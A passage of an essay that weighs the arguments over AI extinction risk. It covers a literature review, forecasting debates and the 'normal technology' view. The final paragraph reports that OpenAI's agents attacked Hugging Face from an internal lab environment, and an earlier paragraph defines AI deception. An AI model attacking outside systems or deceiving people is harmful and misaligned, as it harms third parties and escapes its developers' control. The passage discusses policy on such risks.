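Bareis and colleagues doubt that extinction deserves this much political attention. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases, found 233 entries, and read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that barely touched the subject. They found that the papers made bold claims with little support, offered speculative calculations of tipping points, and often described AI as if it were a person. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few papers discussed who owns the computers, how companies use AI, or what institutions could do about it.

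These are fair complaints about the papers, but Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They reviewed only indexed academic publications, so they left out much of the work that politicians and laboratories read. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the mistake about consciousness. It defines deception, for example, by the false beliefs that a system's behaviour produces in others, without assuming anything about what the system feels.

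Fisher and Severini argue more generally that disagreements about advanced AI are mostly about how technology develops over the long run, and that knowing how to build AI gives nobody special authority on this. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His case is a good reason to distrust steeply rising curves, though today's forecasters at least measure AI itself and can check their curves every few months.

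Narayanan and Kapoor developed an alternative in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect similar delays for AI, which would give governments time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear within a year or two. But slow adoption offers less protection against dangers that start inside a laboratory, where the developers are the first users and no customer has to reorganise anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal environment that the company had thought secure. Stronger defences at companies like Hugging Face would help against such attacks whatever the chance of extinction, so Narayanan, Kapoor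 and the people they criticise can all support this policy.
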